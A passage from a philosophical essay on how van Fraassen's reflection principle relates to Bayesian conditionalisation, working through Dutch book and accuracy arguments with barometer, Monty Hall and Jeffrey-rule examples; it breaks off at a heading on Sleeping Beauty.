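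He draws from this the general principle that a person's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. This is weaker than the equation in the derivation. The agent with the barometer expects to end up between 0.2 and 0.9, so the principle would allow her a present credence of 0.7 as well as 0.43.

The gap can be closed by extending the range requirement. In his discussion of betting, van Fraassen extends it from opinions about events to the expected value of any uncertain quantity. Suppose the forecaster's version extends in the same way, and consider a contract that is in force only if the agent's Saturday credence in rain is 0.9. Under it she receives 10 cents if it rains and pays 90 cents if it does not. On Saturday she must value this contract at zero, provided that she knows her own credence. If that credence is 0.9, the expected gain of 0.9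 × 10 cents equals the expected loss of 0.1 × 90 cents. If it is anything else, the contract is void. The range of values she might give the contract on Saturday therefore contains only zero, so she must also value it at zero on Thursday. But the contract has the same payoffs as buying a ticket on rain given Q for 90 cents, so her fair price for that ticket is 90 cents, as reflection requires. The rest of the derivation uses only coherence at a single time. Someone persuaded by the forecaster can therefore derive P0(E|D) = q without a Dutch book that spans two days.

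Reflection also covers cases in which there is no suitable D. Fuchs and Schack point out that their derivation of conditionalisation works only if the agent can identify an event that she expects to determine her future beliefs. Some coherent ways of updating do not have this form. One is Jeffrey's probability kinematics, a rule for experiences that change a person's credences in several possibilities without making her certain of any of them. Fuchs and Schack say that this rule can also be expressed in terms of reflection. Van Fraassen does not assume that people update by conditionalising on evidence, and much of his paper is about what coherence requires of those who do not. Lewis's equivalence does not apply to such a person if no proposition describes what she will have learned, because there is then no condition to write on the ticket. She can still have credences about her future credences,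 and reflection applies to those.

Seeing conditionalisation as a special case of reflection also helps to settle what kind of rule it is. Fuchs and Schack belong to QBism, a school that interprets quantum probabilities as an agent's own credences. Its members have described conditionalisation in ways that seem to conflict. *FAQBism* (2018), a set of answers to common questions about the school, treats the rule as a condition on "how she should expect that she will modify her beliefs", not on how she must modify them. Stacey (2022), in *The Status of the Bayes Rule in QBism*, quotes an earlier statement that an agent need not always follow the rule "or even expect that she will".

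The derivation shows how both can be right. If the agent is certain that a low reading would bring her credence in rain to 0.9, coherence requires her conditional credence to be 0.9, so she must expect to conditionalise if the reading is low. But suppose she thinks a low reading is equally likely to bring her credence to 0.85 or to 0.95, depending on what else she notices. By the reasoning behind the weather vane example, her conditional credence should be 0.9, which she is sure she will not adopt. She is coherent, but she does not expect her new credence to equal her old credence in rain given a low reading.

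The main drawback of deriving conditionalisation from reflection is that many philosophers reject reflection. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) explains why this might matter even to people who care only about conditionalisation. Both principles have been defended with diachronic Dutch book arguments, so if reflection is not a requirement, such arguments become suspect in both cases. Using reflection as a premise makes conditionalisation more vulnerable still, because the derivation then fails in every counterexample to reflection.

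Suppose the agent knows that low readings frighten her. She is certain that a low reading would move her credence in rain to 0.9, but on Thursday she thinks 0.7 would be the sensible response. Reflection requires a conditional credence of 0.9, but she may well reply that it should be 0.7 and that her nerves are at fault. As Fuchs and Schack present it, the direct argument has the same problem, because it also starts from what she is certain she will believe. Lewis's argument is safer if it applies only to plans she endorses. She does not plan to panic, and the plan she does endorse, moving to 0.7, agrees with her conditional credence. Briggs similarly holds that the Dutch book against people who violate conditionalisation reveals incoherence, whereas the one against people who violate reflection reveals only self-doubt.

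Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, also separates the two, but by what each Dutch book assumes. The book against people who violate reflection depends on assuming that the agent is infallible in ways that the book against people who violate conditionalisation does not. If this is correct, arguing for conditionalisation through a Dutch book for reflection requires assumptions that a direct argument could avoid.

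Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, connects the two principles differently. Maher denies that rationality requires reflection and considers the Dutch book argument for it fallacious. But Maher thinks that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out a change in credences that violates reflection, and conditionalisation and probability kinematics are special cases of this rule. On this view, the frightened agent may keep her conditional credence of 0.7 on Thursday even though she predicts 0.9, but if the conditions hold, it would be irrational for her to make the change on Saturday.

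## When different evidence leads to the same future credence

In the barometer example, each reading would lead the agent to a different credence in rain. Now suppose the barometer has only two readings, high (D1) and low (D2), and on Thursday she thinks them equally likely. Her credence that it will rain on Saturday afternoon (E) is 0.3 given a high reading and 0.7 given a low one, so it is 0.5 overall. But she has resolved to ignore barometers, so she is certain that her credence in rain will be 0.5 whichever reading she sees on Saturday.

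She satisfies reflection about rain. She is certain of Q, the proposition that Pτ(E) = 0.5, so P0(E|Q) equals her present credence in rain, which is 0.5. The expectation form also holds, because her expected future credence is 0.5. But she does not plan to conditionalise, which would move her credence to 0.3 or 0.7.

Fuchs and Schack rule out this case by assuming a one-to-one match. Without that assumption, the second equality in their derivation fails, because P0(E|D1 and Q) is 0.3 and P0(E|Q) is 0.5.

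Their direct argument still works against her because it deals with one piece of evidence at a time. She is certain that she will price rain at 50 cents after a high reading, but she prices the conditional ticket on rain given a high reading at 30 cents. Given that certainty, the bookmaker's three trades would lose her money whatever the reading. She is therefore incoherent over the two days, though applying reflection only to her credence in rain does not reveal it.

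### Adding the evidence to the proposition

Reflection does reveal it if she applies the principle to "E and D1", the proposition that it rains and the barometer reads high. Her Thursday credence in this is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the reading is high, she will be certain of D1 on Saturday, so her credence in the conjunction will equal her credence in rain, 0.5. If the reading is low, her credence in the conjunction will be zero.

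Let Q* be the proposition that her Saturday credence in "E and D1" is 0.5. She is sure that Q* is true if the barometer reads high and false otherwise. Reflection therefore requires

P0(E and D1|Q*) = 0.5.

But the left side equals P0(E and D1|D1) = P0(E|D1) = 0.3. Her present credence in the conjunction, given that her future credence in it is 0.5, is therefore 0.3, which violates reflection. The bookmaker can exploit this with the three trades he used in the direct argument, because a ticket on "E and D1" given Q* has the same payoffs as a ticket on E given D1.

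The expectation form gives the general result in one line. Suppose she plans to have credence q in E after learning D1, and she is sure that she will give D1 no credence if she learns anything else. Her future credence in "E and D1" will then be q if D1 arrives and zero otherwise, so

P0(E and D1) = P0(D1) × q.

Dividing by P0(D1) gives q = P0(E|D1). This holds however many other readings would also lead her to q. The argument from reflection originally required more certainty than the direct argument, but it no longer does once she applies the principle to conjunctions.

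### Comparing all her credences at once

An agent who checks propositions one by one may not know which will reveal a fault. She can instead compare whole credence functions, which assign a credence to every proposition under consideration. For the agent who ignores barometers, the credences in the four combinations of reading and weather determine all the others.

| Combination | Thursday credence | Planned after a high reading | Planned after a low reading |
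|---|---|---|---|
| High reading, rain | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High reading, dry | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low reading, rain | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low reading, dry | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |

The general form of reflection requires the Thursday column to be a weighted average of the planned columns, with the same weights in every row. No weights work here, because any average of the two planned columns gives the top two rows equal numbers, and her Thursday credences in those rows are 0.15 and 0.35. If she planned to conditionalise, the planned columns would be 0.3, 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0.7, 0.3, and averaging them with equal weights would give her Thursday credences.

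Van Fraassen's general reflection, the range principle he drew from the weather forecaster, applies to one event at a time. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, applies a stronger requirement to the whole credence function, which must be a weighted average of the planned ones. Suppose that the two readings are still equally likely, that her Thursday credence in rain is 0.46 given a high reading and 0.44 given a low one, and that she plans to adopt 0.5 and 0.4. Her Thursday credence in each of the sixteen propositions she can build from the four combinations of reading and weather lies within the range of the planned ones. Her credence in rain, for instance, is 0.45. But she does not plan to conditionalise, and her plan violates the requirement on whole functions. The weights would have to be one half each to match her credences in the readings, and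 they would then give 0.25 for a high reading with rain, where she has 0.23.

The proof that general reflection leads to conditionalisation is short. Let D1, D2 and so on form an evidence partition, and let F1, F2 and so on be the credence functions she plans to adopt in response. Assume three things:

- Her present function is a weighted average of the planned ones. For some weights w1, w2 and so on, which are not negative and add up to 1, P0(X) = w1 × F1(X) + w2 × F2(X) + … for every proposition X.
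- Each planned function gives credence 1 to its own evidence, so F1(D1) = 1, F2(D2) = 1 and so on.
- Each planned function gives credence 0 to the rest of the partition, so F1(D2) = 0, F2(D1) = 0 and so on.

First let X be D1. Every term in the average is zero except the one for F1, and what remains is P0(D1) = w1. The same reasoning applies to the other pieces of evidence, so the weights must be her present credences in the evidence. Now let X be "E and D1". Again only the term for F1 survives, since the other functions give D1 no credence. F1 is certain of D1, so F1(E and D1) is the same as F1(E), and

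P0(E and D1) = P0(D1) × F1(E).

If P0(D1) is positive, dividing by it gives F1(E) = P0(E|D1). Since E could be any proposition, F1 is her present function conditional on D1. The same reasoning applies to the other planned functions.

Q does not appear anywhere in this proof. The agent needs a plan, but she does not need credences about her own future credences, and the weights start out as arbitrary numbers that happen to make the average come out right. (Pettigrew points out that the proof also does not assume that what she becomes certain of is true.)

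In 1995 van Fraassen noted the converse, that anyone who conditionalises on an evidence partition satisfies general reflection. He offered reflection as a weaker condition that partly answered the question "if not Conditionalization, then what?" Pettigrew credits the derivation of conditionalisation from reflection to a 1999 paper by van Fraassen. The whole-function version of reflection is therefore as demanding as conditionalisation for an agent who expects to become certain of exactly one item on a list.

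### A contract that always falls in price

The proof doesn't explain why her present credences should be an average of the planned ones. Pettigrew gives a betting argument for this that starts from a geometrical fact. A credence function over four combinations is a list of four numbers, so it can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The weighted averages of two planned functions form the straight line between their points, and those of three usually fill a triangle. The set of all weighted averages of the planned functions is their span. If her Thursday function lies outside the span, then by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat surface can pass between them.

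That surface corresponds to a contract that pays some amount in each combination. Her Thursday credences give the contract a higher expected value than any of the planned functions does, so she will pay more for it on Thursday than she will accept for it on Saturday, whatever she learns in between.

For the agent who ignores barometers, one such contract pays $1 if the barometer proves right, meaning that it reads high and the day is dry, or it reads low and it rains. On Thursday she thinks this 70% likely, so she'll pay 70 cents. After a high reading on Saturday, the contract will pay only if the day is dry, and after a low reading, only if it rains. Whichever reading she sees, her credence that the contract will pay will be 0.5, so she will sell it for 50 cents and lose 20. Like the share trader who is certain of tomorrow's price, she can know the later price when she buys.

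This Dutch book has two trades and needs no side bet. The bookmaker makes the same offer on Saturday after either reading. Pettigrew takes this feature from a Dutch book that Rescorla published in 2020. The bookmaker still has to know her plan on Thursday to choose the contract.

Pettigrew's general proof has the same form. If the contract is worth more than $m′ to her on Thursday and less than $m under every planned function, where m′ > m, she will buy it for $m′ and sell it for $m, so she is certain to lose $(m′ − m). She also violates van Fraassen's extended range principle, because the contract's Thursday value lies outside the range of its planned Saturday values.

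An agent whose Thursday function lies within the span is safe from such losses, whatever set of fair trades the bookmaker offers. We can weight each pairing of a planned function with a combination of reading and weather by the weight of that function times the credence it gives the combination. With these weights, the Saturday trades have an average gain of zero, since each is fair by the credences she would then have. The Thursday trades also average zero, because the weights for each combination add up to her Thursday credence in it. The whole set of trades therefore has an average gain of zero, so it cannot lose her money in every pairing.

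Pettigrew also considers a stricter principle that requires every weight to be positive. When the evidence forms a partition, this means the agent must give some credence to each piece of evidence she plans for. If she gave zero credence to a low reading she still considered possible, she would regard zero as a fair price for a ticket on it. By giving one away, she would lose money if the reading turned out low and break even otherwise.

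### Accuracy in place of money

Other arguments for the same conclusion rely on how close credences are to the truth instead of on bets. A standard measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the credence in each proposition and its truth value, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone whose credences obey the rules of probability expects them to have a lower Brier score than any alternative. Philosophers call measures with this property strictly proper.

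In the 2013 blog post *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization*, Pettigrew discusses the philosopher J. R. G. Williams's argument that a person is irrational if some other credence function is closer than her present one to every function she plans to adopt. For example, if her present credence is 0.5 and her planned credences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.3 is closer than 0.5 to all three. Whenever the present function lies outside the span of the planned ones, some function inside that span is closer to each of them. For the agent who ignores barometers, a credence of 0.25 in each of the four combinations would be closer to both planned functions. Its sum of squared differences from each is 0.25, compared with 0.29 for her actual Thursday credences.

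Pettigrew asks why anyone should want to be close to their future credences. If the reason is that they expect those credences to be more accurate, they should choose the updating plan they expect to be most accurate, and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) showed that this plan is conditionalisation. Williams replied in a comment on the post that the planned credences matter because they are the ideal ones given the evidence, and that it is a fault to be needlessly far from the ideal. Pettigrew then wondered how valuable that ideal could be if it depends on something as personal as someone's prior credences.

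Pettigrew's own version drops closeness as a goal and treats the planned functions as advisers. On this version, it is irrational to have a present function if someone with any of the planned functions would expect the same alternative to be more accurate. After a high reading, the agent would expect her Thursday credences to score 0.79 and credences of 0.25 in each combination to score 0.75, where a lower score is more accurate. The figures are the same after a low reading. With the Brier score, the same people are always irrational on both versions, because the expected score is the squared distance from the planned function plus an amount that does not depend on the function being assessed. The versions differ only in why those people are irrational. The agreement among the agent's future selves does not show that they are right. She could reply that on Saturday she will be ignoring a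 perfectly good barometer, and that the plan is at fault rather than her Thursday credences.

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, avoid choosing between the two points of view by adding the inaccuracy of her Thursday credences to the inaccuracy of the credences her plan gives her on Saturday. They prove that if the plan is not to conditionalise on the prior, some other pair of prior and plan, in which the plan is to conditionalise, has a lower total in every possible case. If the prior obeys the rules of probability and the plan is to conditionalise on it, no other pair has a lower total in every case. The theorem holds for the Brier score and for any other continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up the scores of single propositions in a uniform way.

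One pair that beats the agent's own still treats the two readings as equally likely. Its credence in rain is 0.43 given a high reading and 0.57 given a low one, and the plan is to conditionalise. The table shows the scores for the four combinations. (Scoring all sixteen propositions would multiply every figure by four.)

| What happens | Her Thursday credences + her plan | The alternative prior + its plan |
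|---|---|---|
| High and rain, or low and dry | 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49 | 0.82 + 0.65 = 1.47 |
| High and dry, or low and rain | 0.59 + 0.50 = 1.09 | 0.68 + 0.37 = 1.05 |

The alternative has the better total in both rows, but when the reading is high, its Saturday credences are less accurate than hers if it rains, and its Thursday credences are less accurate than hers if the day is dry. The argument therefore depends on adding up inaccuracy across times. Pettigrew and Briggs allow her to weight one time more heavily than the other, as long as each has some weight. They concede that a sceptic could insist that only accuracy at a single time matters, and they do not know how to settle that dispute. They think it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime. That preference seems reasonable, but the betting argument did not need a premise about the value of past and future accuracy.

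Greaves and Wallace do not need this premise because they judge plans by the agent's Thursday credences. Her expected Brier score on Saturday, by those credences, is 0.42 if she conditionalises and 0.50 if she keeps to her plan. This supports more specific advice, to keep her Thursday credences and change the plan. But they take those credences for granted and assume that she should choose what is best on average, which some theorists of risk deny. Pettigrew and Briggs's argument needs only the rule against choosing an option that is worse than another in every case, and it shows only that she should not combine her credences with her plan. The pair that beats hers raises her conditional credence from 0.3 to 0.43 and lowers her planned credence from 0.5 to 0.43.

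Pettigrew (2020) extends this method from conditionalisation to general reflection. A present function and a set of possible future ones avoid domination in total accuracy exactly when the present function lies within the span of the others. (The stricter principle with positive weights has only the betting argument in its favour.)

However, Pettigrew is not certain that general reflection is correct. Suppose someone's evidence permits two different credence functions. In the evening, after a stressful day, she favours the more extreme one, and she knows that after a night's sleep, with no new evidence, she will favour the milder one. Her only possible future function differs from her present one, so she violates the principle, although each function is reasonable on its own. Pettigrew is unsure whether the two are reasonable together. If they are, neither the Dutch book nor the loss of total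 accuracy is enough to show that she is irrational.

### Evidence the agent cannot state

Now suppose the agent has no barometer, and so has no D to conditionalise on. On Saturday morning she will step outside, and something about the air will change her credence in rain to 0.2 or 0.6, but she will not be able to say what she noticed. Her Thursday credence is 0.4.

In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) asks when conditioning on a proposition in a larger model could represent such a shift, even if the agent cannot express that proposition. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this in 1982 for a shift to a single later credence function. With finitely many possibilities, such a model exists as long as everything with positive credence after the shift had positive credence before it. Huttegger considers a shift from a prior to a set of possible later functions, and proves that a larger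 model exists if and only if the prior is a weighted average of those functions.

The model contains one labelled copy of each original possibility for each possible later credence function. The probability of a copy is the weight of its function times the credence that function assigns to the original possibility. In the example, both weights are 0.5.

| Possibility | Label 1 (later credence in rain 0.2) | Label 2 (later credence in rain 0.6) | Total |
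|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Dry | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The totals are her Thursday credences. Conditioning on label 1 gives rain a probability of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, and conditioning on label 2 gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Conversely, if a suitable model exists, then by the ordinary rules of probability, the prior is an average of the later functions, weighted by the probabilities of the labels.

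Huttegger takes this to show that general reflection is necessary for rational learning. If an agent's shift in credence violates it, conditioning on a proposition, known or unknown, could not have produced that shift. The theorem also bears on a disagreement between Lewis and Jeffrey. Lewis thought that an ideal agent would always conditionalise, and that Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence was advice for fallible people. Huttegger replies that someone who follows Jeffrey's rule and satisfies general reflection has an ideal counterpart who conditionalises in the larger model.

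This is much weaker than conditioning on evidence the agent can state. Suppose we record only the credence in rain of the agent who ignores barometers, which is 0.5 on Thursday and 0.5 after either reading. Then there is a larger model in which she conditions on something irrelevant to rain, such as the result of a coin toss. This model represents her shift correctly but leaves out the barometer. If we instead record her credences in all four combinations, no larger model exists, because her Thursday credence function lies outside the span.

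A larger model can exist even when the later credences are plainly defective. In an example that Huttegger adapts from the literature, the agent will have one of two credence functions, and whichever she has, she will be 90% confident that she has the other. If her prior is any weighted average of the two functions, conditioning in a larger model could produce them. Huttegger concludes that the existence of such a model does not make a shift legitimate, because its labels may be mathematical artefacts rather than real evidence. If the agent were certain on Saturday which function she had, the short proof would apply with "her function is F1" in place of D1, and would yield van Fraassen's original principle, P0(E|Q) = q.

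The labels cannot serve as conditions on a ticket either, because neither she nor the bookmaker can say what label 1 stands for. She can still commit to a price conditional on her own later credence, but that commitment does not determine what she should believe in response to the air.

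## What the evidence must be like for the argument to work

In the barometer example, the agent was sure that she would see exactly one reading on her list, that she would be certain of it, that it would be the true reading, and that nothing else she learned would affect her credence in rain. The phrase "learns D and nothing more" assumes all of this, but real evidence often lacks one or more of these features.

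The derivation uses the four conditions at different points. Let D be a low reading and Q the proposition that her credence in rain will be 0.9. The central line was

P0(E|D) = P0(E|D and Q) = P0(E|Q) = q.

The first equality requires her to be sure of Q if D is true. But she knows that she would adopt 0.9 if she *learned* D. To get from the truth of D to her learning it, she reasons that she will learn one item on the list, that the item will be true, and that no two items can be true together. So if the barometer reads low, she will learn that it does. The second equality requires her to be sure of D if Q is true. Only learning D would take her to 0.9, so this step also assumes that she learns D only when it is true.

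Her certainty that a low reading would lead her to a credence of 0.9 already includes the condition that D is all she learns. This line of argument doesn't directly use her certainty of D on Saturday, but the proofs that use conjunctions or whole credence functions rely on it to show that her Saturday credence in "E and D" equals her Saturday credence in E.

### Three doors

The Monty Hall problem shows why the list matters. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The agent thinks each door is equally likely to hide the car, and she chooses door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, will open one of the other doors to show a goat, picking at random if both hide goats. Let E be the proposition that the car is behind door 1, so P0(E) = 1/3.

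Suppose she plans to condition on the fact that there is a goat behind the opened door. Whether the host opens door 2 or door 3, this rules out one of three equally likely places for the car, and her credence that it is behind door 1 rises to 1/2. She is therefore certain that her credence will be 1/2, but it is now 1/3, which violates the expectation form of reflection. A bookmaker can pay her $1 for a ticket that pays $3 if the car is behind door 1. After the host opens a door, the bookmaker sells her an identical ticket for $1.50, so she loses 50 cents wherever the car is.

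The table lists the possibilities.

| Car | Host opens | Credence beforehand | Goat behind door 2? | Goat behind door 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 | Yes | Yes |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 | Yes | Yes |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 | Yes | No |

"There is a goat behind door 2" and "there is a goat behind door 3" do not form an evidence partition, because both can be true. Her credence in each is 2/3, so the two add up to more than 1. The partition is instead "the host opens door 2" and "the host opens door 3". Her credence that he opens door 2 is 1/2, the total of the first and last rows, and her credence that he opens door 2 and the car is behind door 1 is 1/6. Conditioning on his opening door 2 therefore gives a credence of (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 that the car is behind door 1. Conditioning on his opening door 3 gives the same result, so her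 credence does not change and reflection is satisfied.

The figure of 1/2 still gives the correct price, 50 cents, for a ticket on E that is refunded unless there is a goat behind door 2. But the bet also remains in force in the second row, where the host opens door 3 and she never sees what is behind door 2. The ticket does not match any trade she could plan to make after a door opens, so she cannot use its price to determine what to believe then.

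### Total evidence, and evidence that overlaps

Lewis's reason for conditioning on the total evidence was that a conditional ticket and a planned trade have to coincide. He also argued that a suitable list of possible evidence always exists. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II*, he grants a critic's point that people should not be expected to conditionalise on just any proposition. The proper candidates are maximally specific descriptions of the total evidence that a person has or might have had at a given time. Exactly one of these descriptions must be true, so they form a partition. The partition is finite because people can distinguish only finitely many experiences. On this account, the contestant's evidence includes the sight of the host opening door 2, so "there is a goat behind door 2" does not describe all of it.

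In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow doubts that evidence is always so detailed. Someone who looks up at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning how many stars are in view. Even a full description of what she experiences would need to add that she experiences nothing else. Otherwise, the description of a silent scene would also be true of the same scene with sound.

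If possible pieces of evidence can overlap, conditionalising can expose an agent to a Dutch book. Suppose an agent will learn either D1 or D2 and nothing stronger, and she thinks they may both be true but is certain of neither. Conditioning on either one would raise her credence in "D1 and D2". The bookmaker buys a ticket on "D1 and D2" from her beforehand and sells her one at the higher price afterwards. Gallow extends this strategy to many, but not all, longer lists with overlapping items, and shows that some other ways of updating are immune. Skyrms's proof that people who conditionalise are safe from Dutch books therefore depends on the possible pieces of evidence forming a partition.

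She cannot solve this by raising her present credence to match the later one. Gallow shows, with the same numbers as in the door puzzle, that if she moves from 1/3 to 1/2 in advance, either piece of evidence would raise her credence to 2/3. If she then moves to 2/3, the evidence would raise it to 4/5, and so on. The present and later credences match only at 0 or 1, and neither is a reasonable credence to have in the overlap before any evidence arrives.

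Gallow's main example is designed to counter the suggestion that the contestant misdescribed her evidence and that every overlap would disappear under a better description. A room contains an object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and let us say that three people each think these equally likely. The first is sure that she will learn only the object's colour, the second that she will learn only its shape, and the third that she will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical.

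For the first person, green and blue form a partition, so by the betting argument she should condition on green if she learns it, which gives her a credence of 1/2 in a green sphere. For the second, cube and sphere form a partition, so she should also have a credence of 1/2 in a green sphere if she learns that the object is spherical. If the right response depends only on prior credences and the evidence received, the third person should copy whichever of them learned the same thing. But then her credence in a green sphere is sure to rise from 1/3 to 1/2, so the bookmaker can take her money. Either the right response to "it is green" depends on what else she might have learned, or vulnerability to a diachronic Dutch book is not always irrational. The first alternative is incompatible with the usual form of conditionalisation, and the second with the betting argument for it.

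One reply is that the third person also learns how she got her information. Matthias Hild, who described betting strategies of this kind in 1998, recommended conditioning on the proposition that D is one's total evidence, rather than on D itself. This has the same effect as conditioning on the host's choice of door. If a green sphere is equally likely to produce either piece of evidence, conditioning on "my total evidence is that it is green" leaves her credence in a green sphere at 1/3.

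Gallow objects that people do not always know what their total evidence is, citing an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Someone glimpses a distant clock with no numerals and learns only that the hand lies within a certain interval. She knows enough about her eyesight to be sure that if the hand were exactly at the end of an interval, she would not have learned that it lay within that interval. If she knew which interval she had learned, she could therefore rule out its end point, and she would have learned something more precise. So she does not know exactly what she learned. The intervals she might learn also overlap, so they cannot serve as the list of mutually exclusive possibilities that the argument needs.

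This limits the argument from reflection more than it refutes it. An agent who knows that she will have overlapping evidence but cannot say what her total evidence will be has no D that she is certain will match a future credence. She can still satisfy reflection, but reflection does not then require her to conditionalise.

### When she is certain of something false

People misread instruments, miscalculate and fall for deceptions, so they sometimes become certain of falsehoods. Rescorla (2020), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, points out that Lewis's theorem assumes this never happens. Van Fraassen's betting argument for reflection and Pettigrew and Briggs's argument from accuracy make the same assumption.

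*An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong. An agent has a credence of 0.8 in D and 0.4 in "E and D", so her conditional credence in E given D is 0.5. She plans to adopt a credence of 0.4 in E if she becomes certain of D. On Thursday she pays 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if E and D are both true, and 8 cents for a ticket worth 40 cents if D is false. If she becomes certain of D on Saturday, she sells a ticket worth $1 if E is true for 40 cents. The middle column of the table shows her result.

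| What happens | She sells a plain ticket on E if certain of D | She sells a ticket on E given D in any case |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and she is certain of it | −8 cents | −8 cents |
| D is false, she is certain of it, and E is true | −68 cents | −8 cents |
| D is false, she is certain of it, and E is false | +32 cents | −8 cents |
| D is false and she is certain of something else on the list | −8 cents | −8 cents |
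| D is true, she is certain of something else, and E is true | +52 cents | −8 cents |
| D is true, she is certain of something else, and E is false | −48 cents | −8 cents |

She may make money if she is wrong about D, so this is not a Dutch book against someone who might be wrong. Rescorla solves this by making the Saturday ticket conditional on D as well, which gives the last column. If she is certain of D, she considers 40 cents a fair price for this ticket, just as she would for a plain one. If she is certain that D is false, she expects to refund whatever she receives, so any price seems fair to her. The bookmaker can therefore make the same offer whatever she believes, and she loses 8 cents in every case.

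Rescorla assumes that the agent and the bookmaker become certain of the same item, whether or not it is true. If the bookmaker knew better than she did, her losses would not show that she was irrational. Rescorla also proves the converse, that an agent who conditionalises on whatever she becomes certain of is safe from a Dutch book of this kind. (A later paper by Rescorla extends both results to evidence that had an initial probability of zero, such as the exact position of a needle on a continuous dial.)

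A simpler repair would be to ignore the cases in which D is false, since an agent who is certain of D has ruled them out. She would still have to agree on Saturday that she was about to lose 8 cents. Staffel and De Bona think that ignoring these cases makes the argument too weak. Someone who knows that she sometimes becomes certain of something false can reasonably ask whether conditionalising is the best policy even then, and Rescorla's theorem answers that question.

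The improved theorem saves the direct argument for conditionalisation, but it does not save the argument through reflection. Van Fraassen's principle applies to D as well as to E. For a future credence of 1, it requires

P0(D|Pτ(D) = 1) = 1.

Anyone who satisfies reflection must therefore be sure that she will never be certain of D when it is false, so the assumption that her evidence is true is part of the principle itself.

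Suppose the agent thinks high and low barometer readings equally likely, and expects to misread either one 10% of the time, whatever the weather. Her credence in rain is 0.9 given a low reading and 0.2 given a high one. If she conditionalises, she will adopt 0.9 whenever she becomes certain of a low reading. But on Thursday she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a certainty would be mistaken, so her credence in rain given that she adopts 0.9 is only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, which violates reflection. If she instead adopted 0.83 when certain of a low reading, she would satisfy reflection about rain, but Rescorla's bookmaker could take her money.

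This example also shows how Pettigrew's derivation from general reflection could do without the assumption of truth. If we consider only the barometer and the weather, the agent's Thursday credences are an average of the two credence functions she plans for. They are no longer an average once we include propositions about what she will be certain of. On Thursday she gives a credence of 0.05 to the possibility that the barometer reads high and she is certain that it reads low. If she knows on Saturday what she is certain of, both planned functions give this possibility zero credence, so no average of them can equal 0.05. General reflection therefore allows for mistakes only if it leaves out the agent's opinions about her own future opinions.

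An agent who knows that she misreads one barometer in ten would do better not to become certain of the reading. If the barometer appears to read low, she could have a credence of 0.9 that it does.

### Evidence that leaves nothing certain

Jeffrey's rule tells her what to do next. Let D1, D2 and so on form a partition, and suppose that an experience changes her credences in them. Her new credence in E should be

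Pτ(E) = P0(E|D1) × Pτ(D1) + P0(E|D2) × Pτ(D2) + …

The rule weights each old conditional credence by her new credence in its condition. If she is certain of one condition, the other terms are zero and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalisation.

Diaconis and Zabell illustrate it with a radio broadcast of Shakespeare. The reader on the recording is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and beforehand the listener thinks the two equally likely. After hearing the voice, she gives Olivier a credence of 0.8. She recognised the voice, more or less, and it would be absurd to demand a list of the vocal features that persuaded her. Let E be the proposition that the recording dates from before 1950, and suppose that her credence in E was 0.6 given Olivier and 0.2 given Gielgud. It was therefore 0.4 before the broadcast. Afterwards it should be

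0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the experience leaves her credences conditional on each Di unchanged, so that Pτ(E|Di) = P0(E|Di) for every i. A recording full of crackle would violate this condition, because crackle is evidence of an early date whoever is reading. If it raised her conditional credences to 0.7 and 0.3, her new credence in E would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The rule would still give 0.52, because it uses the old conditional credences.

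Reflection explains when she should expect the condition to hold. Suppose that she will know her own credences after the broadcast, and let F be one of the credence functions she might then have. Applied to every proposition at once, reflection requires her present credences, given that she will have F, to be the same as those in F. So F(E|Olivier) must equal her present credence in E given both that the reader is Olivier and that she will have F. Now suppose she thinks that her reaction to the voice will be relevant to the date only through what it indicates about the reader. Then adding "she will have F" to the condition makes no difference, and

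F(E|Olivier) = P0(E|Olivier and she will have F) = P0(E|Olivier) = 0.6.

The same reasoning gives 0.2 for Gielgud, and the rest follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The agent used this reasoning to get from D to Q in the original derivation, except that a judgement of irrelevance now replaces the one-to-one match. The reasoning also shows what she is committed to beforehand. If she thinks crackle likely, she cannot make that judgement, and reflection does not require her to follow Jeffrey's rule.

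Skyrms's betting argument for the rule needs a second stage, in which an announcer names the reader after the broadcast. Suppose hearing the voice has lowered the listener's credence in an early date (E) given Olivier from 0.6 to 0.5, and the announcer then names Olivier. She conditionalises and prices a ticket on E at 50 cents. If she bought the conditional ticket for 60 cents before the broadcast, the bookmaker can now buy it back for 50 and make 10 cents. Gallow notes that someone who never hears the announcement needs a further reason to follow the rule, because the bets against her depend on the announcement.

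Overlapping evidence causes trouble here too. In the experiment with the coloured object, suppose that either a quick glimpse will raise the third person's credence in green from 2/3 to 5/6, or a brief touch will raise her credence in a sphere by the same amount. By Jeffrey's rule, her credence in a green sphere will rise from 1/3 to 5/12 either way, and the bookmaker can profit from the difference. Hild's remedy is harder to apply here, because if the third person could state the proposition that she had had such a glimpse, she could condition on it and would not need Jeffrey's rule.

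### Sleeping Beauty

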